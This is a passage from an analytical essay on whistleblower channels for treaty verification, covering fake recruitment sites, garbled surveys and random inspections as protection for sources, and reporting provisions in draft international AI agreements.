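Much of this evidence would fit either an Israeli or an Iranian operation. A Mossad recruiter and an Iranian spy-catcher seek the same disaffected officers, so they would advertise in the same places and ask the same questions. In CyberScoop's *Iranian hackers using social media, job recruitment sites to lure Israeli spies*, Ben Read of Mandiant said he did not know how many people had fallen for the sites, but that a seven-year campaign was presumably having some success. Success might also explain why a genuine Israeli campaign lasted that long.

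On 7 March 2025 Google added a notice to the Mandiant report saying that it was reviewing the assessments "in light of new evidence". It did not describe the evidence or name another suspect.

Six months later, the reporters Fang and Poulson (2025) described very similar advertisements with a much clearer connection to Israel. *Digital Fragments Unveil Online Campaign to Flip Iranian Nuclear Scientists* used Google's public advertising records to trace five sets of Persian-language advertisements, shown in at least 19 countries. The same advertising account had placed them all. Some led to Mossad's official contact form, and others offered tax-free jobs at consulting firms that apparently did not exist.

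Poulson also quotes the website of a related campaign, Blue Message, which called itself a "recruitment center for esteemed personnel and employees" of Iran's security agencies. In Mandiant's translation, one of the disputed sites had used almost the same phrase, with "respected" in place of "esteemed". Poulson does not mention Mandiant's sites, so the link between the two campaigns rests on their similar wording and methods, and somebody could have copied the phrase.

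The link to Mossad's real form is stronger evidence but not proof, since anyone can buy an advertisement that leads to a genuine website. The Russian impostors included real contacts to make their sites look trustworthy. Linking to the real form would be an odd choice for Iranian counterintelligence, though, because some of the people it wanted to catch would end up talking to Mossad. The advertising account's registration is also inconclusive. Poulson's *Google suspends ad account linked to Atlanta influencer* reports that the account was in the name of an Atlanta comedian's production company, and that the comedian denied knowing about the advertisements after Google suspended the account in January 2026.

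The sites that Mandiant attributed to Iran may therefore have been Israeli. If so, the firm wrongly warned people about a genuine channel and then, by its own account, helped to shut it down. News outlets such as Arab News repeated the attribution. If Mandiant's original attribution was right, the notice about a review may have encouraged somebody to trust a fake site. An Iranian officer looking at the same page on a phone would have had much less evidence than Mandiant, which had technical data and years of experience with Iranian hackers.

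Iranians reacted to Blue Message with the same uncertainty. Its sign-up page acknowledged that readers "may think this is a trap", and several people on X raised that suspicion. Even when a service wants people to recognise it, they may be unable to tell whether an account is genuine. Mossad's official website links to its Persian Telegram channel, which confirms that Mossad runs it. But NDTV's *Mossad Intensifies Efforts To Engage Ordinary Iranians Amid Iran-Israel War* describes an X account called "Mossad Farsi", with more than 60,000 followers, that has no such confirmation. A broadcaster who appeared in its videos said that Mossad ran it. The Israeli prime minister's office did not answer when the news agency AFP asked.

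### When reporting stops being worth the risk

Even a small chance that a channel is fake can deter a source from using it. Suppose the engineer who knows about the undeclared warehouse values a successful report at 1 and getting caught at −50. If p is the chance that the channel is a trap, the expected value of reporting is (1 − p) − 50p, which is positive only when p is below 1 in 51, or about 2 per cent. More generally, if getting caught is L times as bad as a successful report is good, the limit is 1 in (L + 1).

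The figure of 50 is an assumption and is probably too low for many sources. Iran summarily executes the people it catches working for Israel, according to ProPublica. At a ratio of 500, the limit falls to 1 in 501.

The calculation also assumes that the genuine channel always works. In Portnoy's model, about one report in twenty passed the first stage. If only that share of reports leads to anything, a source who would lose 50 should accept a trap risk of no more than 1 in 1,001. If every genuine report succeeds but the inspectorate exposes one source in a hundred, the tolerable risk of a trap drops from 2 per cent to just under 1 per cent.

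At these levels, a few fakes can deter people from using a genuine channel. If 5 per cent of searches for the inspectorate lead to a fake, the engineer should say nothing. But if the engineer can recognise four fakes out of five and never mistakes the real site for a fake, only one in 96 of the sites the engineer accepts is fake, and reporting is worthwhile again. An inspectorate may gain more from helping people to recognise its real site than from trying to shut down every imitation.

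The engineer acts on an estimate of the risk, which may be far from the truth. Even a well-meant warning can raise that estimate above 2 per cent. An inspectorate that discovers a fake therefore faces a dilemma, because keeping quiet leaves people in danger. Its warning should at least explain how to find the real address.

Some people will report anyway. Vitaly Stepanov says he sent WADA about 200 emails, and he doesn't seem to have done so by calculating the risks. But fake channels will tend to discourage cautious people first, and they may be the people who would have protected themselves best.

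Fake channels do not deter an intelligence officer from sending a false tip, because he has nothing to fear from a trap set by his own side. Suppose an inspectorate receives 40 honest tips and 10 planted ones a year. If fear of traps stops three-quarters of the honest tips, the planted share rises from a fifth to a half, even though the state sends no more planted tips than before.

### Publishing the address in several places

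The simplest defence is to publish the inspectorate's address through several independent routes, so that a forger would have to falsify all of them. The Freedom of Russia Legion has one official website, listed on its Wikipedia page, and one official Telegram account for applicants. Mediazona and the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media advise readers to compare names character by character and treat any difference as a sign of a fake.

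This is good advice for somebody who already has the correct address, but anyone else has to start from a page that might be false. Wikipedia can help, but anyone can edit it. An inspectorate could do better by printing its address in the treaty itself and repeating it on member governments' websites and in newspapers and radio broadcasts abroad.

Checking a channel through several sources helps only if the sources are independent for the person checking. If three independent sources each had a 5 per cent chance of being false, the chance that all three were false would be 1 in 8,000. But if the engineer finds all three through one search engine that the state controls, their agreement may be very weak evidence that the channel is real. Each extra check can also leave another entry in the state's internet logs.

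A treaty could make such checks look less suspicious by requiring every relevant workplace to display the address, so that everyone there would see it without having to search. The accused state might display a false address, but inspectors could check the posters during routine visits. They could also run test searches from inside the country, much like Portnoy's test letters. A state that recognised the testers could still show them the correct page and send its own citizens to a fake one.

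### Proving that the inspectorate is real

Cryptography can provide stronger proof that a channel is genuine. The inspectorate publishes a public key, a long number that anyone can use to encrypt a message so that only the holder of the matching private key can read it. The inspectorate can also sign its replies with the private key, and recipients can use the public key to check the signature. An impostor without the private key cannot read the encrypted messages or forge the signature.

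This means visitors have to verify the key instead of the address, because a fake site can offer its own key. People are also bad at comparing long strings of characters. The false Tor address on the copied CIA site had 56 characters before ".onion" and started with letters that looked like the agency's name, so it would have fooled a visitor who checked only the beginning. A short code printed on the workplace poster would make the comparison easier, but it would have to be long enough to stop a forger from producing a key that matched it.

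A source could also ask the inspectorate to prove its identity publicly, for instance by posting an agreed phrase on its official website the next day. An impostor working alone could not post the phrase there, but could forward the request to the real inspectorate and claim credit when the phrase appeared. The test is therefore safe only if encryption also prevents the impostor from reading the messages that follow.

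An inspectorate can make some traps easier to recognise by announcing what it will never do. A promise never to make the first approach would let people recognise a courier like "Johnny" as a fraud, and a promise never to ask for the names of disloyal friends would do the same for a questionnaire like Sterbova's. These promises would do little against a copied website that people find themselves and that contains only a blank message box.

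### Meeting in person

Security services can fake face-to-face meetings, which may seem safer than trusting a website and have also been suggested for employees of AI companies. In Kámen, the victims saw uniforms and a guarded building, but they were deceived about all of it because the StB's agents had chosen the place and led them there. A source should choose a meeting place that a forger could not easily control, such as the IAEA's headquarters in Vienna, which would be very hard to imitate.

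Many people with access to military secrets cannot travel there freely, and those who can may have to explain the trip. Counterintelligence officers can also watch the entrance. In ProPublica's account of one Iranian recruit, a relative abroad gave his name to an Israeli spy, and the two sides exchanged encrypted messages before he travelled to a neighbouring country to meet a Mossad officer. The relative's involvement may have made the approach easier to trust, but an inspectorate would rarely have such a person to vouch for it.

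The engineer could also talk to inspectors who are already in the country. The accused state has checked their identities and has to treat them as genuine, so the engineer could be fairly confident that they are real inspectors. But escorts would notice an employee who approached the inspectors. The engineer would not stand out if the inspectors spoke privately to all sixty people who know about the rotor workshop. The state might well refuse to allow this, or insist, as Iraq did, that senior officers sit in.

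## Models and experiments on hiding which inspections follow from a tip

An inspectorate can hide a tip by also inspecting some sites nobody has reported, much as private interviews with all sixty people would hide the engineer. Economists call this garbling, which means deliberately adding randomness to reports or responses so that no single response proves someone reported. The theory comes from work on crime and intimidation, and the first test outside a laboratory took place in garment factories in Bangladesh.

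### Why predictable inspections silence sources

In *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019) model an authority that depends on reports it cannot verify. A principal can intervene, an agent may misbehave, and a monitor knows what the agent has done and can report it. In a treaty, the principal would be the inspectorate, the agent would be the accused state, and the monitor would be the source. The agent can credibly threaten to punish the monitor if the principal intervenes.

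A stripped-down version shows why this threat works. Let σ₁ be the chance of an inspection after a report and σ₀ the chance of one without a report. The source gains b if a report leads to an inspection, and the state threatens a punishment of size r after any inspection. Reporting is then worth σ₁(b − r) to the source, and silence is worth −σ₀r. The source reports only if

r < bσ₁ / (σ₁ − σ₀)

If the inspectorate never inspects without a report, σ₀ is zero, and any punishment larger than b keeps the source quiet. The state never has to carry out the punishment, because there is no inspection if the source stays silent. The inspectorate receives no reports and may wrongly conclude that there are no violations.

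Random inspections force the state to threaten a harsher punishment. If inspectors visit every site with a tip (σ₁ = 100 per cent) and 20 per cent of sites without one (σ₀ = 20 per cent), the state has to threaten 1.25b instead of b, which is not much harder for a government that can imprison people. The inspections at sites where nobody reported anything matter more, because the state must then either punish loyal staff, including centrifuge engineers who are hard to replace, or abandon its threat.

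The main result is that a working policy needs 0 < σ₀ < σ₁, so that inspections are more likely after a report but sometimes happen without one. An inspection then doesn't prove that somebody reported. Chassang and Padró i Miquel conclude that principals who respond too closely to reports shut down the channel. The argument is weakest for a regime that doesn't mind punishing the innocent. Saddam Hussein's government, which reportedly killed a source's relatives, might have accepted a few wrongful arrests.

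### How random inspections lower suspicion

A state may also punish people according to how strongly it suspects them, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the size of that suspicion. Suppose the state thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that someone has reported any given site. The inspectorate visits every reported site and 1 per cent of the others, chosen at random. When inspectors arrive somewhere, the chance that they are following a tip is

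0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01) = 0.67

An inspection therefore raises the state's belief in a tip from 2 to 67 per cent. If the inspectorate visits 20 per cent of the unreported sites, the belief rises only to 9 per cent. The price is a large number of extra inspections:

| Share of unreported sites inspected | State's belief in a tip after an inspection | Inspections per 1,000 sites |
|---|---|---|
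| 0% | 100% | 20 |
| 1% | 67% | 30 |
| 5% | 29% | 69 |
| 20% | 9% | 216 |
| 100% | 2% | 1,000 |

Raising the random inspection rate from 1 to 20 per cent adds 186 inspections per 1,000 sites, which makes the total workload about seven times as large. Some of that effort would be worthwhile anyway, since random visits may uncover violations that nobody reported.

An inspectorate can keep the chance that an inspected site was reported at the same 9 per cent with far fewer inspections if it ignores most tips, because that chance depends only on the ratio between the inspection rates for reported and other sites. If it visits 5 per cent of reported sites and 1 per cent of the others, it needs only about 11 inspections per 1,000 sites, but it follows up just one tip in twenty. With 30 inspections at the same ratio, it could visit about three of the 20 reported sites.

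In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (2023), Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues use the model to suggest a way to build up from such a low level. The authority starts with few interventions and makes them less revealing until people are willing to report. It then intervenes more often while keeping the information in each intervention the same. In the example, it raises both inspection rates together, from 5 and 1 per cent towards 100 and 20.

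Ignoring most tips also makes it harder for an intelligence service to provoke inspections by planting false ones. If a tip raises a site's chance of inspection from 1 to 5 per cent, the service has to plant about 25 tips, each on a different site, to gain one extra inspection. If a tip raises the chance from 20 to 100 per cent, five planted tips gain four extra inspections.

Even a 9 per cent belief in a tip may be too high for the engineer, one of three people who knew about the last lorry. Suppose the state punishes one of the three at random, with a probability equal to its belief in a tip. The engineer's risk of punishment is then 3.1 per cent after reporting and 0.6 per cent after staying silent, because a random inspection may raise the same suspicion. If punishment is 50 times as bad as a successful report is good, the extra risk of about 2.5 percentage points outweighs the benefit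 by about 1.23 to 1. The inspectorate would have to visit about 24 per cent of unreported sites before the engineer should report.

These figures also assume that the share of sites reported stays at 2 per cent. If random inspections encouraged more people to report and the share rose to 6 per cent, an inspection would raise the state's belief that the site had been reported to 24 per cent, even with one in five unreported sites inspected. More reporting therefore weakens the protection unless the inspectorate also adds random visits.

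### What a follow-up reveals to the sender of a probing tip

Bayes' rule also gives the amount a probing tip can reveal. Suppose the state that sends one thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that inspectors already know of the site. The inspectorate follows up 80 per cent of tips about sites it knows, because they fit with other evidence, and 10 per cent of tips about sites it doesn't know. If a follow-up comes, the state's belief becomes

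0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.77

If nothing happens, the belief falls to 9 per cent, so the state learns something either way. It would infer from the silence that the site is probably still secret, which may be what it wanted to know.

A uniform response removes this information. If the inspectorate follows up equally often whether or not it already knew of the site, the belief stays at 30 per cent after either a follow-up or silence. However, uniform follow-ups are less efficient. Under the original policy, 100 such tips lead to 31 follow-ups, 24 of them on sites the inspectorate already knew about. Following up 31 per cent of all tips would take the same amount of work but cover only about nine of the known sites. To cover 24, the inspectorate would have to follow up 80 tips.

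The inspectorate could reduce this loss by handling the new tip separately from its older evidence. If it already knows about the warehouse, it can continue its planned investigation on the original dates and decide what to do about the tip as if the older file did not exist. Any letter to the state must follow the same rule and mention the warehouse's address only if the tip did.

Partly random responses lose their value if the state keeps sending tips. Under the original rates, follow-ups to two tips about the same site would raise the state's belief to 96 per cent, if the inspectorate decided each case independently. Even if it followed up 40 per cent of tips about unknown sites instead of 10, five follow-ups in a row would raise the belief to 93 per cent. It would be better to make one random decision per site and keep to it when more tips arrive. None of this would work against a state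 that could read the inspectors' papers, as Iran apparently did.

### Garbled surveys in Bangladeshi garment factories

Boudreau and colleagues tested garbling on workers who had reason to fear their supervisors. They worked with a clothing manufacturer that employed more than 25,000 people and wanted to know how its managers treated them. Interviewers from a Bangladeshi university institute telephoned employees of two plants outside working hours and asked whether their line supervisors had threatened, physically harmed or sexually harassed them in the past year.

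The researchers randomly assigned some workers to answer directly and others to a method called hard garbling. This method recorded every "yes" as "yes", but also recorded two in every ten responses as "yes" whatever the worker had answered. Interviewers explained this beforehand, so workers knew that a recorded "yes" would not prove they had complained. The automatic complaints hide the real ones, just as random inspections of unreported sites hide which inspections follow from a tip.

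Even with the automatic complaints, anyone who has the totals can estimate how many workers meant to complain. If 24.6 per cent of recorded answers are "yes" and the garbling rate is 20 per cent, the intended share is (0.246 − 0.2) / 0.8, or about 5.7 per cent. But a supervisor who saw one worker's "yes" would have only a 23 per cent chance of being right if he assumed that she meant to complain.

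The team interviewed 2,245 workers, 63 per cent of those it tried to recruit. Most of the others did not answer the phone. The team dropped 101 interviews because one interviewer had entered the answers wrongly, and one more because the worker was under 18. Of the remaining 2,143 workers, 1,021 received garbled surveys.

Hard garbling raised reports of threats by 4.5 percentage points from 9.9 per cent, physical harassment by 4.4 points from 1.5 per cent and sexual harassment by 4.8 points from 1.8 per cent. The study describes the increase for physical harassment as 290 per cent, which is so large because few workers reported it when asked directly. The true increase is plausibly between about 2 and 7 points, and is very unlikely to be zero.

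Two other precautions had no clear effect. Some interviewers first chatted about family and hobbies to build trust, and some did not ask for the worker's team or supervisor. The friendly conversation may have made men less willing to talk to the interviewers, who were all women. An inspectorate should not assume that a sympathetic manner or a form without names will have much effect on its own.

It is less certain why garbling worked. The explanation included a general assurance that "it's safe to report an issue", and workers may have believed this without following the rest. But more than nine in ten correctly answered both questions about how the method worked, and the increases were still at least 3.6 points when the researchers counted everyone who got one wrong as having answered "no". The researchers also asked all the workers directly about one sensitive issue, whether supervisors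 had blocked requests for leave. Those who had just heard the assurance were no more likely to say yes, which suggests they understood that garbling protected only some of their answers.

False complaints could also explain part of the increase, since garbling protects liars as well as victims. The researchers checked whether garbling had more effect on workers with at least eight years of schooling, who were more likely to be eligible for a supervisor's job, and found no consistent pattern. This is some evidence that ambitious colleagues weren't lying to get promoted, but it doesn't show whether hostile states would file false complaints. *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2018) found in a laboratory experiment that protecting whistleblowers increased reporting, but that unfounded claims then made prosecutors less inclined to investigate.

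*Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan for a larger trial that should help to explain the effect. The researchers planned to survey 5,377 workers and compare garbling rates of 1 and 20 per cent, while giving everyone more similar assurances. If 5.7 per cent of workers meant to complain, a leaked "yes" would be genuine 86 per cent of the time at the 1 per cent rate. Workers who understand the odds should therefore prefer the higher rate, unless any deniability at all is enough for them. The survey also includes a question about fatal accidents, so that the researchers can find false positives by checking answers against newspaper reports. According to the plan, two further surveys had already reproduced the main effect.

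### Why the randomness must be automatic

An older survey method, randomized response, leaves the randomness to the respondent. A worker might roll a die in private, say "yes" on a one or a two, and otherwise answer truthfully. But a worker who fears a supervisor can ignore the die and say "no". If everyone with nothing to report does this, every "yes" is truthful, and the die no longer protects the workers who say it.

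Chassang and Zehnder's *Secure Survey Design in Organizations* (2019) compared the methods in laboratory experiments. Hard garbling did better than direct questions, as predicted. But randomized response, which in theory should have been no better than asking directly, worked much better than expected. In further experiments, behaviour moved towards the predictions when players could learn from others' results. The published version (2024) also reports that false accusations slightly but persistently distorted the estimates.

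Governments have years to learn and can share what they learn, so an inspectorate would be unwise to rely on the better-than-expected result. If a treaty asked loyal employees to send the inspectorate an empty message now and then, so that genuine messages would not stand out in the state's internet logs, frightened employees would not send any. A program on every employee's work phone could instead send an encrypted message of the same length each day, whether or not the employee had something to report. The state could still tamper with the phones, but employees would not have to take a risk to protect each other.

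### A garbled survey at the rotor factory

The factory experiment is more like private interviews with a whole workforce than like a tip. Interviewers telephoned the workers, so answering did not single anyone out, whereas an engineer who contacts an inspectorate has already taken a risk.

Inspectors could try the same method with the sixty people who know about the rotor workshop, asking each whether the state has left any relevant site out of its declaration. If three of them truthfully say yes and the system independently gives each "no" a 20 per cent chance of becoming a "yes", the inspectorate should expect about 14 "yes" answers. If all sixty say no, it should expect 12, give or take three, so it could not reliably tell the two cases apart.

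Choosing exactly 12 people in advance for an automatic "yes" would solve this. Boudreau and colleagues call this method blocked garbling and used a version of it in Bangladesh. Any total above 12 would then show that somebody had said yes, and the chance that all three informants were among the 12 is below 1 per cent. But a state that obtained the answers could also subtract 12, so if it saw 15 positive answers, it would know that at least three people had said yes. One confused or malicious employee could also raise the total to 13.

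The inspectorate would still not know where the warehouse was. A computer can add false "yes" answers to hide a real one, but it cannot easily invent a warehouse, delivery schedule and lorry that would stand up to examination. Garbled surveys are therefore more useful for choosing which factory to inspect more closely than for replacing a detailed tip.

The Bangladeshi workers also knew that nobody would act on their individual answers, and senior managers received only overall results. The experiment is good evidence that garbling makes people more willing to answer, but it did not test what happens when an authority uses garbled reports to decide whom to investigate. Boudreau and colleagues suggest mild responses to such noisy evidence, such as sending a manager on a training course, but a treaty inspectorate has few comparable options when a report concerns an undeclared warehouse.

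### Problems in applying garbling to treaties

Most treaties cover too few sites to hide a tip well. Suppose a country has five relevant laboratories and its government thinks each has a 20 per cent chance of having been reported. If the inspectorate visits every reported laboratory and a fifth of the others, an inspection raises the government's belief that a laboratory was reported to 56 per cent. Even if inspectors visited all five, that belief would stay at 20 per cent, because inspections cannot reduce an existing suspicion.

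Undeclared sites pose a different problem because there is no list of them to sample at random. An inspectorate might have to make one that includes every large warehouse within a day's drive of a declared plant. σ₀ is zero for challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention because each one follows a request, so the accused state always knows that somebody accused it.

Random visits also burden states that have done nothing wrong. At the 20 per cent rate, intelligence services would get 196 more opportunities per 1,000 sites to misuse an inspection. Staff at those sites may also fall under suspicion, because garbling protects the engineer partly by making other people look as if they might have reported.

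Repeat visits remove much of the protection. If the inspectorate returns every year to a reported site and inspects a new random 20 per cent of the others each year, a second consecutive inspection raises the state's belief in a tip from 9 to 34 per cent. A third raises it to 72 per cent, higher than after a single inspection at the 1 per cent rate. To avoid this, inspectors would have to return to randomly chosen sites as often as to reported ones, which would multiply the cost.

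A fixed quota of random visits is easier to budget for but can be just as revealing. If a country knows that it will receive exactly two random inspections a year, it can infer that something other than the random draw prompted a third. Deciding each random visit by an independent draw would hide a tip-driven visit better, but the inspectorate could not predict its workload.

The accused state also has to believe that the other inspections are random. The inspectorate cannot prove this by publishing its draws, because any inspected site missing from the list would be one with a tip. It could let a trusted auditor check the draws in secret, but the auditor would then know which sites somebody had reported. The inspectorate will also always be tempted to cancel random visits when money is short. If the state suspects this, it will take the remaining inspections for responses to tips even when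 they aren't.

With so few tips, an inspectorate would struggle to tell whether garbling was working. Chassang and Padró i Miquel show that an authority can evaluate its policy from unverifiable reports if it accounts for how the policy changes what people report. The experiment in Bangladesh had about a thousand workers in each group to compare, but an inspectorate that doubled its random visits and received two tips instead of one would learn almost nothing from the difference.

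### Waiting for a second source

An inspectorate could hold each tip until another source reported the same site, instead of adding random inspections. This arrangement, called a reporting escrow, would suit a warehouse known to eleven people better than it suits harassment, where a second report is less likely. In the Bangladeshi data, a team with one victim of sexual harassment willing to report it had only an 8 per cent chance of having a second. In *Demand for Voice & Remedy Among Bangladeshi Garment Workers*, Boudreau, González-Torres and Chassang describe a trial, still running when they wrote, of an escrow on a workers' helpline. They had trained workers in 167 factories to use the helpline, and calls about non-urgent problems rose by 44 per cent, but calls about urgent ones did not increase.

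An escrow is also especially vulnerable to a probing tip. If the inspectorate acts as soon as two reports match, the state can report its own site and wait. Any reaction proves to the state that somebody else had reported the site. To avoid this, the inspectorate would also need to act on some single reports, which brings back the cost of random inspections.

Sources may also hesitate to report if they expect to be the only one. In *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility*, Pei and Strulovici (2019) study an offender who can commit crimes against several people. When the penalty for conviction is large compared with the benefit of each crime, each potential accuser is more willing to report if others do too. But the offender has a reason to limit the number of victims, so a real victim is less likely to be joined by other accusers. The reports can become almost worthless as evidence, and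 one remedy is a lighter penalty.

This fits a state that lets only one worker know about each part of a programme. It fits the warehouse less well, because all eleven people know about the same violation. Reducing the penalty for nuclear cheating to encourage reports would also be hard to defend, because the penalty is meant to deter cheating.

### When the details identify the source

Random timing does little to protect a source whose tip contains something only a few people know, such as the lorry's departure on the night of 14 March. If inspectors ask for that night's gate log, the state will consider how likely a random visit was to produce the same request. Even if 20 per cent of unreported sites receive inspections, a team choosing one night at random would pick 14 March only once in 365 visits. The request therefore raises the state's estimated probability of a tip to 97 per cent.

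If inspectors asked for the whole year's log at every site they visited, the belief would stay at 9 per cent, and they would still get the page they wanted. They could do the same with staff lists, delivery records and rooms, using a standard set of requests broad enough to cover whatever a source might mention. They would have far more paper to read, every innocent site would face more intrusion, and host states would probably object. The inspectors would also have to spend as long on each of the other 364 nights as on the one they came for, at least while their escorts were watching.

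## Whistleblower channels in draft AI agreements, 2024–2026

No treaty yet limits the training of AI models, so the designers of a reporting channel for AI laboratories can still build in cover for sources from the start. Researchers have published several designs since 2024, concentrating on how to persuade insiders to come forward and how to get messages past a hostile government. They have written much less about what that government might learn by sending its own message through the channel.

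Most of the designs aim to detect secret training runs, the weeks or months of computation, usually on thousands of specialised chips, that produce a new model. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), Wasil, Reed and colleagues counted insiders among the "national technical means" that a country can use without another's consent, alongside satellite images and customs records. They suggested anonymous channels, legal support and payment for verified information. They expected violators to keep teams small or prevent employees from making contact, and thought that regular in-person interviews might get around attempts to prevent contact.

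Counting insiders as a national tool is awkward because if one government runs a channel to collect reports from another government's AI staff, the second government will see it, with some justification, as recruiting spies. Later designs make the channel part of the agreement, so that the accused state has consented to it.

### Visits that every employee makes

Baker and colleagues propose in detail how interviews could work. Each state would regularly send its relevant AI staff to a building that the inspectorate has secured, such as an office near the laboratory. Staff would meet inspectors in person because encryption protects a message in transit, but not a person who types it in view of a security camera or on a computer the employer has tampered with. All visits could last the same amount of time, so that nobody would stand out by staying to talk.

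Equal visits of 20 minutes would take 200 hours per round for a laboratory with 600 relevant employees. If inspectors wanted an hour with anyone who had something to report, they would have to give everyone an hour. Some chipmakers and cloud companies have around 100,000 staff, so Baker and colleagues would mainly invite the most relevant people. A violator could leave relevant people off the list or send impostors. Inspectors could compare the list with publications and social media, and check whether visitors know what their jobs require.

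Employees could also use the visit to check what their laboratory has declared. The simplest arrangement needs only a personal computer, onto which the laboratory loads a declaration, such as its account of how it divided its chips among projects. An employee reads the parts that concern their own work, while representatives of both sides stand where they can't see the screen. The inspectorate takes away only a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, to confirm that the laboratory has declared the same thing elsewhere. An employee who has never heard of a secret training run might still notice that the file lists chips as idle in a week when the employee was using them.

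This design protects against fake channels better than any of the others. A counterintelligence service would find it very hard to substitute its own building, because the agreement would name the real one, the employer would send people there, and their colleagues would go too.

It does less against probing tips, because a loyal employee can deliver a planted story in person and watch how the inspector reacts, which may reveal more than a letter from the inspectorate would. Baker and colleagues also want the two sides to agree in advance what inspectors may ask, so that employees can tell their employer if an inspector presses them for trade secrets. This is a reasonable check on the inspectors, but it gives the state a reason to question every employee who met one and compare their accounts. If inspectors ask only the staff of one data centre about events in March, the state learns where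 they are looking. The inspectorate could reduce this risk by asking everyone the same questions and using interviewers who have not seen the file.

The visits could also help foreign intelligence services, because an intelligence officer working as an inspector would get regular private meetings with a rival's best AI researchers and could look for people to recruit. Baker and colleagues suggest that a national verification office could hire citizens of third countries to conduct the interviews. That would reduce the risk, although UNSCOM's experience suggests that it also matters who pays the interviewers and where they will work next. The parties would also agree limits on what employees may disclose. Employees could describe a suspected violation and say where to look, but could not hand over models, data or code outside a system designed to keep them confidential.

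### One office for tips, intelligence and inspections

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a full treaty. The institute is an American organisation that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a limit that a thousand Nvidia H100 chips running at 40 per cent of their top speed would reach in about 29 days.

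An Information Consolidation division would receive declarations, intelligence from member states and reports from individuals, who could remain anonymous. An Executive Council, which at first would consist only of the United States and China, could propose and approve challenge inspections, either at a member state's request or because of the division's analysis. *Article X* of a related draft treaty, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contains much the same provisions but different voting rules. Both drafts borrow from the Chemical Weapons Convention and change it in important ways:

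| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Draft agreement, November 2025 | Related draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council vote | Three quarters can stop an inspection | All members must approve an inspection | A majority must approve an inspection |
| Vote for the accused state | No | Not excluded if it is a member | Not excluded if it is a member |
| Access to an undeclared site | Up to 108 hours after inspectors land | Within 24 hours of the call | Within 24 hours of the call |
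| Inspectors | OPCW staff, none from either state | People both states have approved | Inspectorate staff both states have approved |

Handling whistleblower reports, satellite images and intercepted calls in one office gives sources some cover, because the accused state cannot easily tell which kind of evidence prompted an inspection. But the office would also be an extremely valuable target for spies, and it would need strict compartmentalization to keep its analysts from connecting names with reports.

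Another clause of the November 2025 draft removes much of that cover. The coalition's technical body must give the United States and China all the information it receives or generates, and may not "filter or withhold" any of it. If a Chinese engineer reported a secret training run in China, the Chinese government would be entitled to the report. The draft also promises not to disclose a source's identity unless strictly necessary. Even if that promise counts as an exception, the Chinese government would still get the rest of the report, which might be enough to identify the engineer.

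The clause is sensible because neither power would trust a body that could hide things from it. The drafters could keep most of the benefit by exempting individuals' reports about a Council member and leaving those to staff from other countries. Washington and Beijing might refuse, since each would have to accept that foreign staff held accusations it could not read. Article X of the related treaty has no such clause, which makes it safer for sources.

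As written, the clause would let the two powers read the files, so they would not need to send probing tips. Any other state would still have a reason to send such tips, and neither draft contains a defence against them.

Both drafts do more about inspections provoked by false tips. The United States could not use a false tip to get inspectors into a French data centre without China's agreement, and France could reject individual inspectors. But the consensus rule would also let the United States or China veto an inspection of itself, however good the evidence. The majority rule in the related treaty removes that veto if the Council has enough members, but also makes it easier for a group of allies to send inspectors somewhere for their own reasons.

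Both drafts also limit challenge inspections to 20 a year in each country. This caps the opportunities for spying, but the limit is high by historical standards. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a nuclear test ban, and the United States asked for seven (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). A state could try to use up a rival inspectorate's annual allowance with planted stories before starting its own violation. Convincing the Council 20 times would be difficult, but three or four wasted visits might make it slow to approve the next one.

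The drafts' worst gap is their weak protection against fake channels. They require each state to set up domestic reporting channels that connect to the international one. An employee who used the domestic channel to report a violation by the government might be revealing themselves to the authorities involved. The state would not need to imitate an American army post or register a misspelled web address, because the treaty would require it to run the channel. Exposing a source without authorisation would violate the agreement, but under the November 2025 draft the Council would have to agree that a violation had occurred, and the state responsible might be one of its members.

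### Whistleblowers alongside sting operations

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) starts from the November 2025 draft and examines how governments could check compliance with a ban on certain kinds of research. This is harder than finding a large training run. According to work that Scher cites, researchers used the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to develop about half the innovations behind two leading models. No known method could reliably find every group of chips that small, so inspectors would depend heavily on information from people.

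Scher lists 28 possible methods and considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most promising for finding secret projects. He suggests anonymous channels, rewards, and asylum for sources and their families. He also recommends teaching researchers how to report. Being taught by inspectors, rather than by their government, would help researchers recognise the genuine channel.

Some of the other methods would undermine the channel. Scher suggests sting operations and "false-flag recruitment" to catch researchers willing to join a secret project. If a researcher refused such an offer and reported it, inspectors might end up investigating their own side's operation. More importantly, once inspectors had posed as recruiters, researchers would have good reason to distrust anyone who approached them, even someone genuine. The StB's false couriers had this effect on Czechoslovak army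 officers.

Interviews are also a problem, because a source cannot speak freely in front of the government they are accusing, as UNSCOM found in Iraq. Scher suggests that a researcher's home country might oversee interviews to prevent misconduct, and the November 2025 draft also allows this. Baker and colleagues' private visits are much better for letting sources speak freely.

Scher also suggests that at least five employees from different divisions regularly sign a statement that their organisation is not doing banned research. An employee who refused to sign would send a signal that the employer could see. Scher concedes that these statements would not work against a highly competent violator. He also suggests research on lie detection, which Baker and colleagues decline to recommend because governments could abuse it. If lie detection worked, a state could use it to question every employee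 about what they had told the inspectors.

Scher writes that whistleblowers "pose little risk of co-option" compared with more intrusive methods. He seems to be thinking mainly of surveillance and repression, and he is right that a reporting channel is a poor tool for watching a whole population. But his claim is too optimistic about espionage. A channel that can trigger an inspection is useful to anyone who wants an inspection to take place, and the paper offers no way to identify a planted tip.

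### Payment after confirmation

Paying for tips will attract some invented ones, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when inspectors can confirm an allegation independently. Wasil and colleagues similarly suggest paying for verified information. The model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their information. In a 2016 case, Merrill Lynch paid $415 million and three whistleblowers received $83 million.

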